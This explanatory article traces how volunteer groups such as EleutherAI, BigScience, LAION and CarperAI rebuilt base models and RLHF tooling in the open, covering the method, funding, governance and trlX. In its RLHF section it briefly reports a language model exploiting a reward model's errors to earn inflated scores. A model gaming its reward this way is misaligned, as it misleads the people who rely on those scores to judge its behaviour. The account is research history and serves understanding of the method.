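# How volunteer open research collectives shaped access to alignment techniques

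## Preference tuning and the groups that set out to copy it

Preference tuning trains a language model further on people's judgements of which of two or more answers is better. In the early 2020s OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn models that only continued text into assistants that answer questions and carry out instructions. Both are frontier laboratories, firms that train the most capable models of their time, and both treat preference tuning as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. From 2020 on, groups outside these companies rebuilt the underlying models, and later the tuning methods, in public. Some were volunteer collectives, which anyone can join and whose mostly unpaid members coordinate online. Non-profit institutes, startups and universities worked alongside them, often involving the same people.

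### Why a base model follows instructions badly

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters until those probabilities fit an enormous collection of mostly web text. This objective does not include what the user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model OpenAI announced in 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. It answered a question about what a certain list does in a short program with four multiple-choice options.

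Both outputs are reasonable predictions of text, since writing exercises come in lists and questions about code come from quizzes. The researchers picked these prompts to make their point, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. OpenAI's paid raters preferred the answers of the tuned model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a well-chosen prefix to put it in an instruction-following mode lowered that figure to 71%.

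### Three steps from base model to assistant

OpenAI's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the examples. The roughly 13,000 training prompts came partly from the contractors and partly from customers who typed them into OpenAI's online interface.

The second step replaces writing with ranking. Contractors saw between four and nine model-written answers to the same prompt and put them in order, and nine answers in order yield 36 pairs. On such pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single score, *r(x, y)*. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

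$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would prefer it about 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the predicted probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, producing a larger correction. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The scores also reflect the inconsistency of human judgement. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and its reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data just under 70% of the time.

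In the third step the SFT model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

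Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning makes an answer ten times as probable, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the tuned model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is fitted to the sort of answers that contractors happened to see. If it overrates some odd kind of answer, PPO will tend to produce more of that kind. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, tuned a language model against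 one and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the answers higher than the independent one did, a sign that the language model was exploiting its errors.

It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps prevent this. Anthropic gave it a weight of 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely lowered the reward by more than 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought it might be "wholly unnecessary". To address the problem, they gave crowdworkers newly tuned models about once a week and retrained the reward model on the resulting comparisons. OpenAI kept the penalty but found that it did not fix a different problem, which was that tuned models did worse on some public benchmarks, such as reading comprehension. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the PPO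 updates recovered most of the lost performance.

Tuning improved the answers so much that raters preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It also took little computing for anyone who already had the base model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the SFT run for their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day) and the PPO run took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself.

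### Where the method came from

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, training them to continue a text in a given style and to write summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues developed the summarisation work further in 2020. For InstructGPT, in March 2022, OpenAI largely reused the training set-up from the 2019 and 2020 papers but applied it to a wider range of tasks. The prompts now covered whatever customers were asking for, from brainstorming to rewriting.

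Anthropic's paper followed in April 2022. The company's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used no human-written example answers and considered only feedback collection, the reward model and reinforcement learning essential.

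Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at a range of standard language tasks, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters held steady or improved. They warned that alignment research done only on small models could reach wrong conclusions. If they were right, a university group that correctly followed the published recipe on a small model could still be misled, so the finding mattered a good deal to people outside the laboratories.

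### What outsiders lacked, and what access consists of

Most outsiders had only a small model. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 model, over worries about malicious use, but released it later that year. It kept GPT-3's model files and offered developers a web service instead (InfoQ, 2021). By early 2022 dozens of large language models existed, but *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) listed only five freely downloadable families of conventional text-predicting models larger than GPT-2. The biggest had 13 billion parameters, and one of the five did not run with its published code. All of these were base models. CarperAI complained in October 2022 that instruction-tuned models were "either locked behind APIs or not released". These APIs let outside programs send requests to a model but not inspect it.

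The weights, a model's trained parameters, were the most visible thing missing. To repeat or alter preference tuning, a group also needs code, data, computing power and know-how.

Outsiders could not reproduce OpenAI's prompts, which came from its own customers, but Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons and argued that alignment data should be a public good. Anthropic conceded that language models can do harm but claimed that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". That was too strong, and the same paper contains the counterexample: anyone who can train for harmlessness can reverse the reward and train for harm. Ziegler's team had once done something similar by accident, when a bug reversed the reward and their model drifted towards negative sentiment.

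Practical know-how is the hardest part to pass on. OpenAI found that training a reward model with the full 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so it used one with 6 billion instead. Anthropic's researchers wrote that practitioners rely on many tweaks that can be found only by experiment, and that they had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large models. Castricato (2023), who led CarperAI, described PPO as quickly becoming a challenge to implement and scale. Evaluating a finished model also takes skill. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI recalled that its volunteers had noticed that scoring the text of each answer on one multiple-choice test, instead of its letter, changed the results about as much as going from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion.

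In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is what people need to use it. They divide access into resourcing (whether people can obtain and pay for the hardware), technical usability (whether the software and interfaces let them operate the component) and utility (whether its qualities, such as the languages it handles, suit their purpose).

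Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone may download its parameters, but a student with only a laptop could not practically use them. Running the model in reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices before servers and electricity. Running it at its original precision and full input length takes twelve, or $300,000. Fully retraining its parameters takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about forty such processors.

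Under the same framework, a closed model behind a cheap web interface does well on resourcing and usability because the company provides the hosting, and it may be more accessible than an open model for someone who only wants answers. But preference tuning changes a model's parameters, so a researcher who wants to test a new variant needs the weights and enough hardware to alter them. Smaller models need less hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on the stronger model's outputs) can run on a personal computer.

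### The groups

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, the first of these groups, in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) described the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group was a volunteer collective until early 2023, when it became a non-profit research institute with funders that included Stability AI and Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. As of late 2026, it has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

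EleutherAI's first contribution was base models. On 21 March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo in two sizes, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile, a text collection of about 800 gigabytes that the volunteers had assembled because OpenAI had not published its own. They had considered the models practice runs and left them in storage for months, and were surprised that anyone cared (EleutherAI, 2021). GPT-J-6B followed in June 2021 and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. The group then trained GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, on 96 Nvidia A100 processors provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. It released the weights on 9 February 2022 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use (EleutherAI, 2022).

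GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest freely available language model of its kind, though GPT-3 was almost nine times its size. By the end of 2022 it was tied with two other models for sixth, and the largest public model was as big as GPT-3. None of EleutherAI's releases in this line had preference tuning, so EleutherAI supplied the expensive starting point and left the three steps above to others.

BigScience, a research workshop convened by Hugging Face, produced BLOOM, one of the larger public models. Its participants worked in an invitation-only chat space. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research in a private one. Phang and colleagues held that neither group paid much attention to technical alignment, though this is EleutherAI's view of its peers and predates OpenAssistant, LAION's best-known work on assistants. OpenAssistant,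 a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, released its first dataset and models on 15 April 2023, as Stanley (2023), a contributor, announced. Nous Research began as an online group of volunteers who tuned other people's released models and later became a venture-funded company.

Hugging Face was a company throughout. It runs the website where most people download open models, and it maintains TRL, a software library for preference tuning.

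CarperAI is harder to classify. Louis Castricato started it inside EleutherAI in the spring of 2022 because nobody in open source was attempting models like InstructGPT. That October it released a tuning library, trlX, and announced a plan to train and publish an instruction-following model with several companies, including Hugging Face and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Its announcement called it a lab within the EleutherAI collective. Habib, writing for another partner, called it a subsidiary of Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. Both descriptions were partly accurate. By the end of 2022 CarperAI had more than 40 volunteers alongside 13 full-time members. Castricato also served for a time as Stability AI's head of language models, and the planned 70-billion-parameter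 model was to train on Stability AI's supercomputer.

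## How the collectives organised people, computing power and decisions

EleutherAI kept no membership list, and people on its Discord server became members by calling themselves members. In 2022, while volunteers still ran the group, Phang and colleagues described how this arrangement produced finished research.

### How an EleutherAI project ran

A project usually began when a member brought a new paper, or a question left over from earlier work, to one of the public channels on EleutherAI's server. That person typically ran the first experiments alone and, if the results drew interest, recruited collaborators from the server. Once the group had worked out what it wanted to do, it could ask for a share of EleutherAI's pooled computing power, such as an allocation of GPUs (the processors that do most AI training). The project might also get its own channel, where everyone on the server could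 follow its progress, and people who dropped by sometimes helped to fix a problem. When the work was done, the team announced it to the whole server.

Almost all of this happened in writing, so members in distant time zones could work on the same problem. Newcomers could search old conversations to see why a team had made a choice or which experiments had failed. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

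Formal publication was sometimes slower. In 2021 members shared VQGAN-CLIP, a method for generating images from text, as a notebook that others could run and modify, and many variants followed. The formal paper took about a year, according to EleutherAI. Such delays give others time to publish the idea first. Phang and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of working in public, since a company or a well-funded university group could read a suggestion on the server and run the experiment sooner. EleutherAI began citing its own tweets and blogging about findings it had no time to write up. The group admitted that this did not always work and decided to accept that others would sometimes publish first.

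Volunteers also drifted away. Enthusiastic recruits might deliver late or not at all, and without pay EleutherAI had few ways to keep them. The lack of oversight of conversations is harder to fix. EleutherAI reviewed its major releases for possible harm, but it could not review every conversation in advance, so it relied on members' judgement about what to post. Moving sensitive topics into private channels would have given it some control, but would have reduced the openness that had attracted people.

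### BigScience and LAION

BigScience began in late 2020 and early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the bodies behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 GPUs, discussed what the machine could do for AI. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that the talks soon turned to a language model of about 100 billion parameters, and that the project took shape as a request for a large grant of computing time. The model it produced, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters.

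The organisers began with ten proposed working groups and ended with thirty, on subjects from model architecture to law. Members talked in Hugging Face's company Slack, a workplace chat service, where they could see the channels of the groups they had joined. Participation was more open than EleutherAI's label of "invite-only" suggests. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), one organiser says that 200 to 300 targeted invitations were followed by an open call, which drew around 1,000 people. Working documents were in a shared folder that everyone could read by default.

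More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 who contributed directly to the released work. Most participants were unpaid, judging by a closing survey that only 24 people answered.

BigScience meant to decide by consensus, with working groups settling the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. The grant made that difficult because the Jean Zay supercomputer was available only at certain times. Groups had to work simultaneously on tasks they should have done in order, such as setting rules for data and then collecting it. When a decision was due, Hugging Face often supplied the staff to meet the deadline. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time, only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say, according to Linåker and colleagues.

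Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, thought it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without the company's resources. Because the workshop never became a legal entity, employees of other companies could join without much oversight from their managers, but BigScience could not pay contributors or cover costs other than computing. A developer from EleutherAI criticised the arrangement more harshly, telling Linåker's team that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus".

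LAION grew out of a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. According to Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher in Hamburg, founded it in 2021 with others including Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a German public institution. LAION's own server eventually had more than 25,000 members. It also had a second, private server, which gave it some protection from the scooping that troubled EleutherAI, but outsiders could not follow the work there until LAION chose to share it.

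LAION's main product was data, which needs far less computing than a large model. Volunteers used web pages collected by the non-profit Common Crawl to match images with their captions, without checking the pairs by hand. They had 3 million pairs within weeks, 400 million after three months and later more than 5 billion. In Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, Schuhmann put the cost at perhaps $10,000 in donations. Hugging Face made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, offered in the chat to pay for computing. The volunteers thought he was a crank until they received GPU time worth about $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque later launched Stability AI, which trained its image generator on LAION's data and hired two LAION researchers. Schuhmann turned down job offers and kept teaching.

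### From volunteers to paid staff

By early 2023 EleutherAI had decided that its main limit was how little spare time its contributors had. Many core members had taken other jobs or started organisations, including two founders who left for a new safety company. When it announced its non-profit institute, EleutherAI wrote that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors". Over twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took charge, with guidance from a board of directors.

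The Decoder listed the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design-software company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit had made it possible to accept company funding.

Several of these backers had already been supporting the volunteers, on varying terms. EleutherAI had relied mostly on a Google programme that lends processors to projects and expects them to share their results publicly. CoreWeave supplied computing in return for models that its customers could use. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023) reported that this supply was unreliable and sometimes disrupted EleutherAI's plans. The group's founders had come together to build a model the size of GPT-3, but the group shelved it for technical and funding reasons.

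Biderman defended EleutherAI's independence from its sponsors, saying that it did not build models at the request of companies and that relying on one technology company would have been more dangerous. Some evidence supports her. By 2025 the funders also included two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, and Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put the annual budget at under $3 million. Staying independent also meant losing staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had hired EleutherAI employees away at three or four times their pay.

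The institute had twenty-odd full-time researchers in 2023 and has 15 staff in 2026. They maintain openly licensed training text and software, study how models learn, and develop safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive further tuning. They no longer try to release the largest public model, because others with far bigger budgets do that.

EleutherAI, which once received computing power from CoreWeave and Google, now also supports other groups. It has passed more than $1 million to community projects and offers computing time, grants and fiscal sponsorship, which lets a group without legal status receive money through an established charity. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month in over thirty countries.

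In 2020 a stranger could simply start helping EleutherAI. Its Discord server is still public, but it now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe. Beginners can instead apply to its *Summer of Open AI Research*, a five-week online programme in which small groups work under a mentor for 6 to 30 hours a week, depending on the project. Applicants need no research experience, but organisers choose among them.

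LAION is still a non-profit in 2026 and works on open models that handle text, images and sound. Its OpenAssistant project closed in 2023.

### What developers at fourteen projects reported

Linåker and colleagues give the widest view of how such groups work. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They looked for candidates among text-generating models on Hugging Face whose base model others had adapted more than 100 times, and ranked the 250 most downloaded by downloads and discussion. No community-driven projects stood out in that list, so they added EleutherAI, BigScience and others by hand.

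That gap fits an earlier finding they cite, that 1% of the models on the site account for 99% of downloads, so very few published models reach many users. Other work they cite describes these users as "nomadic". They gather around a new model, try it out and move to the next one, seldom staying to maintain the old one. Most of the maintenance that does happen aims to improve performance, whereas software maintainers spend more of their time fixing faults and adding features.

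Developers described social, economic and technical motives, often within the same project. EleutherAI and BigScience wanted to recreate models that OpenAI had kept closed. The National Library of Norway publishes what it can because the public pays for it, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence finds that openness helps it recruit. Some benefits went to companies that had not organised the work, as when BigScience participants later took its code and techniques to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere.

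Linåker and colleagues sorted the projects into five types by who ran them: a single company, one research institute, several institutes together, a grassroots group sponsored by a non-profit, or a grassroots group sponsored by a company. EleutherAI is a grassroots group sponsored by a non-profit, and BigScience was one sponsored by a company. EleutherAI still has a good deal of central control. A core team decides what goes into the training and evaluation software, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users, while volunteers organise their own projects in other channels.

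Outsiders helped to collect data before training and adapted models after release, but the developers described little open collaboration on the steps between, when a group turns its base model into an assistant. Groups might share an unfinished model with a trusted partner or publish a tuning dataset, but they did most of the work internally. Public projects that let outsiders help with preference tuning, such as CarperAI and OpenAssistant, were therefore unusual even among open projects.

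The researchers chose well-known, mature projects, so the study provides little evidence about groups that failed. They interviewed developers but not users, and people tend to describe their own collaborations favourably. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects and hosts most of the models. The researchers also note that safety hardly came up in the interviews.

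### Testing ideas from open-source software

People have studied how volunteers build software together since the 1990s, and EleutherAI consciously borrowed from that tradition. Its 2022 paper repeats the most famous line of Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond contrasted the "cathedral", the closed way most commercial software was developed, with the "bazaar" of Linux, a free operating system whose many users test and repair frequent releases. By this reasoning, opening up model training should bring many corrections.

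An EleutherAI developer told Linåker's team that GPT-NeoX, the group's training software, rarely receives outside contributions because few people have the expertise. Anyone can read the code, but some faults appear only when it runs on dozens of GPUs, so finding them requires that much hardware. Raymond's prediction that open development would draw many contributors is more accurate after release, when people can test and adapt a finished model on smaller machines. Linåker and colleagues conclude that most projects are what Raymond called cathedrals, built by a small group, during training and become bazaars, open to many contributors, afterwards.

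O'Mahony and Ferraro (2007), in *The emergence of governance in an open source community*, found that the volunteers who assemble and maintain Debian, a version of Linux, gradually accepted formal authority but limited it by democratic means. Their study covered 13 years of the project's history, according to Machado, in *Study on Debian Governance and Social Organization*. The members eventually settled on a broader form of authority than they had first designed. Debian has a constitution and elected leaders, which Sadowski, Sadowski-Rasters and Duysters (2007), in *Transition of Governance in a Mature Open Software Source Community*, treat as part of what a maturing community needs to coordinate its members.

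EleutherAI acquired directors and a board within three years but, unlike Debian, did not adopt democratic governance. When co-founder Connor Leahy stepped down, he announced that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to "my trusted friends". A group without a membership list has no obvious electorate, and the people who sign agreements with donors need authority that those donors recognise. BigScience came closer to Debian's model. Its participants wrote an ethical charter together and adopted the final version by questionnaire, though Hugging Face still made the final decisions on the project.

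Informal rules can also keep people out. *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities* describes groups that never wanted rules and ended up with unwritten ones, which newcomers struggle to learn and established members can use to block decisions. Some of BigScience's survey respondents reported a similar problem, saying that people who joined late had trouble finding a place among so many groups and channels.

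Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) deals with shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. The ones that last tend to have clear limits on who may use them, rules that users help to write, and some way of watching for abuse. GPU time fits this model much better than software does, because hours used by one project are unavailable to others, while copying a program leaves just as much for everyone else. Ostrom's work therefore suggests that the collectives would keep discussion open and restrict access to computing power, which is roughly what they did. EleutherAI let anyone join its discussions but made projects ask for computing time, and BigScience allowed only Hugging Face's staff to deal with the supercomputer's operators.

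Unlike Ostrom's fishers and herders, who had some lasting claim to the resource they depended on, the collectives used machines that belonged to companies and states. The collectives' own rules gave them no right to computing power the following year.

Kostakis and Tympas (2025) warn in their opinion essay *AI as commons* that volunteers' work can enrich companies more than the volunteers themselves. Large companies grew rich on the free software behind the internet, much of it built by volunteers, while many contributors earned nothing directly. LAION fits this pattern. By 2023 Stability AI was seeking a $4 billion valuation for a business built largely on data that Schuhmann's unpaid team had assembled. But Stability AI also paid for some of LAION's and EleutherAI's computing, so both sides benefited, though very unevenly.

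In *Working in Public* (2020), a book about the people who maintain open-source projects after the initial excitement has passed, Nadia Eghbal argued that many widely used projects depend on a handful of maintainers, whose attention runs out long before the supply of users and casual contributors does. Her account fits the collectives better than the others discussed here. SpeakLeash, a Polish group that builds language models, told Linåker's team that it had about 100 active members on Discord and more than 3,500 passive ones. Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages, decided to hire a community manager because volunteers kept moving on. Development of trlX, CarperAI's tuning library, ended, as Eghbal would have predicted for software whose core team disperses.

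### Why a model is harder to share than code

When participants in an open-source project disagree, the standard remedy is for the unhappy side to copy the code and carry on separately, which programmers call forking. This gives leaders a reason to listen. BigScience's participants could copy the software and documents but not the project's allocation of computing time on Jean Zay, so whoever held that grant controlled the project.

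People can fork a finished model in a limited sense by tuning it further. A Meta employee told Linåker's team that users had uploaded around 60,000 retuned versions of the company's Llama models. However, these improvements rarely make it into the original models. In ordinary software, a programmer can submit a ten-line fix that everyone receives with the next update. Improvements to a model are harder to merge because its behaviour is spread over billions of parameters, and two separately tuned versions do not combine as neatly as two edits to a text file.

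Mistakes in a released model also last longer than mistakes in published code. Nobody can recall either one, but most users of code want the corrected version, while someone who values a model for its fault can keep the old copy. LAION had the same difficulty with data. It offers a form for requesting the removal of an image, but people had downloaded the dataset thousands of times before many of those requests could arrive.

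Combining volunteers' computers over the internet might ease the shortage of hardware, but the machines would have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary large-scale training, each machine works on different text, and all of them exchange corrections to the model after each step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections takes up 20 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre can send that in under half a second, but a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would need about 27 minutes for each of the many thousands of steps in training.

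In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a way around this called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then shares only the overall change to the model. Prime Intellect, a startup, used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents, finishing in November 2024. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on a trillion tokens took about a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3. Each machine held eight data-centre GPUs, so the contributors were not hobbyists with gaming computers.

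Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet, because much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do without constant communication. In 2025, Prime Intellect used this approach to train the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2, starting from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Outside contributors' computers generated answers, and the company's system used them to update the model. Later that year, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 GPUs for the larger INTELLECT-3. Nous Research, by then a company, built Psyche, its own network for pooled training, and began training a 40-billion-parameter model on it in May 2025.

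These projects weaken the claim that serious training requires a single data centre. They did less to give volunteers control, since in both cases a company wrote the software and chose the model, and outsiders lent hardware. The 40-billion-parameter model was also less than a quarter the size of BLOOM, which was trained on a state supercomputer three years earlier.

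## Open software for reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference tuning takes much less computing than training a base model. Memory was a bigger obstacle for outsiders, because PPO has to hold several large models at once.

### Why PPO needs so much memory

RLHF with PPO uses four models: the language model being trained, a reference model, a reward model, and a value network. The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model and supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the value network predicts that score while the answer is still incomplete. PPO compares the prediction with the actual result, then makes a token more probable if the result was better than predicted and less probable if it was worse.

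One size of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of research models, has 6.9 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a copy that only has to run takes about 14 gigabytes. Training a copy with Adam, the standard optimiser, commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 110 gigabytes in total. Those 16 bytes hold the two-byte weight, a two-byte gradient (the correction computed at each step), a four-byte high-precision copy of the weight and two four-byte running averages that smooth the corrections.

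The reference and reward models add 14 gigabytes each, for a total of 138. A separate value network of the same size must also be trained, which brings the total to about 250 gigabytes, not counting working memory. The larger version of Nvidia's A100, the usual data-centre GPU of 2022, had 80 gigabytes of memory, and the best gaming cards of that year had 24.

Developers can avoid keeping most of the fourth model in memory by attaching the value network to the language model as a small extra output. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), the paper on CarperAI's tuning library, counts three full-sized models in memory. It also notes that PPO is slow because the language model has to write new answers token by token before each update, which can take ten times as long as learning from them.

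### TRL and trlX

Leandro von Werra began TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) around the start of 2020. It re-implemented the 2019 method of Ziegler and colleagues in PyTorch, the programming framework most AI researchers use. At first it did little more than steer the sentiment of text generated by a small model.

Castricato experimented with PPO in 2021, before he started CarperAI, and found nothing he could use. In Interconnects' early-2024 *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he remembered TRL as "an abandoned library that was very buggy". He and Alexander Havrilla copied its code to add support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for spreading training over many GPUs. They meant to contribute the change back but ended up rewriting the whole library, and CarperAI grew out of that work. The team put trlX on GitHub in October 2022. In the library's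 documentation, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the developers thank von Werra for TRL, which "initially inspired this repo".

CarperAI described trlX as the first public implementation of OpenAI's technique that could train models with billions of parameters. Its developers had designed it around EleutherAI's cluster, for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and their own engineers. Interest in the library grew rapidly when ChatGPT appeared that November, but Castricato recalled that it came mainly from bloggers and beginners. People wanted help with 400-million-parameter models, while his team was working on models a hundred times larger.

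CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs to run PPO on models with 70 billion parameters or more. One program generated answers and another updated the model, so the team had to keep moving billions of changed weights from the second program to the first. Castricato did not think they ever found an efficient way to do this. They also had to train the value network separately before starting on the language model. PPO did not work at that scale without this and many other tricks.

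### Making the method fit on smaller machines

For users with less hardware, CarperAI built several memory-saving methods into trlX. The best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a matrix of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned model uses

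$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is a small number. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, *A* and *B* together contain 8,192.

Havrilla and colleagues tested this on an easy task, training models to write text with positive sentiment. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the highest reward. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it trained only 0.03% of the parameters, about 2 million, and cut memory use threefold. Most of the saving comes from storing gradients and running averages only for the added weights. The original weights and the intermediate results of each calculation still take up memory, so memory use falls much less than the number of trained parameters.

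Another method freezes the lower layers of the language model so that the tuned model and the reference model can share one copy of them. In the 6.9-billion-parameter example, freezing half the layers leaves about 3.45 billion parameters that need the full 16 bytes each. This reduces the memory for both models from 124 gigabytes to about 69. The 44% saving is close to the "nearly 50%" that Havrilla and colleagues measured on their larger models.

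The researchers could freeze about half the layers before the reward began to fall. Freezing all but two lowered it more, especially for large models. On harder tasks, freezing also kept the tuned model closer to the original, which sometimes made the KL penalty unnecessary. They report that LoRA and frozen layers together made RLHF possible for medium-sized models on a single consumer GPU.

The third method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), replaces PPO itself. It learns offline, from a fixed collection of answers, so the model does not need to write new ones during training. ILQL trains small additional outputs to estimate a Q-value for each possible next token, which is the reward expected after choosing that token. When the finished model writes, ILQL raises the probability of tokens with high Q-values.

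CarperAI assigned a reward of +1 to every answer a person had chosen and −1 to every answer they had rejected. This removed the need for a reward model and worked better than using a reward model's scores. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the scores sometimes rank the rejected answer above the chosen one, whereas the +1 and −1 labels always match the person's choice.

ILQL and LoRA can also be used together. The researchers measured how long each set-up took to reach its best reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The GPU-hours below are the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

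| Model tuned with ILQL | Parameters trained | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | All | 32 | 156 | 83 | −1.88 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | LoRA on the last 8 layers | 16 | 28 | 7 | −1.89 |
| Pythia 6.9B | All | 16 | 286 | 76 | −1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | LoRA on all layers | 16 | 58 | 15 | −1.68 |

LoRA cut the cost by a factor of 11 for the larger model and 5 for the smaller one, with almost no loss of reward. The LoRA runs used a different learning rate, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the savings could bring an experiment within a university group's budget.

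### Repeating OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments

To check that trlX worked, Havrilla and colleagues repeated two published experiments for which the laboratories had released data. One was OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study (Stiennon and colleagues). Its dataset contains about 130,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote the post, plus comparisons in which OpenAI's contractors chose the better of two summaries.

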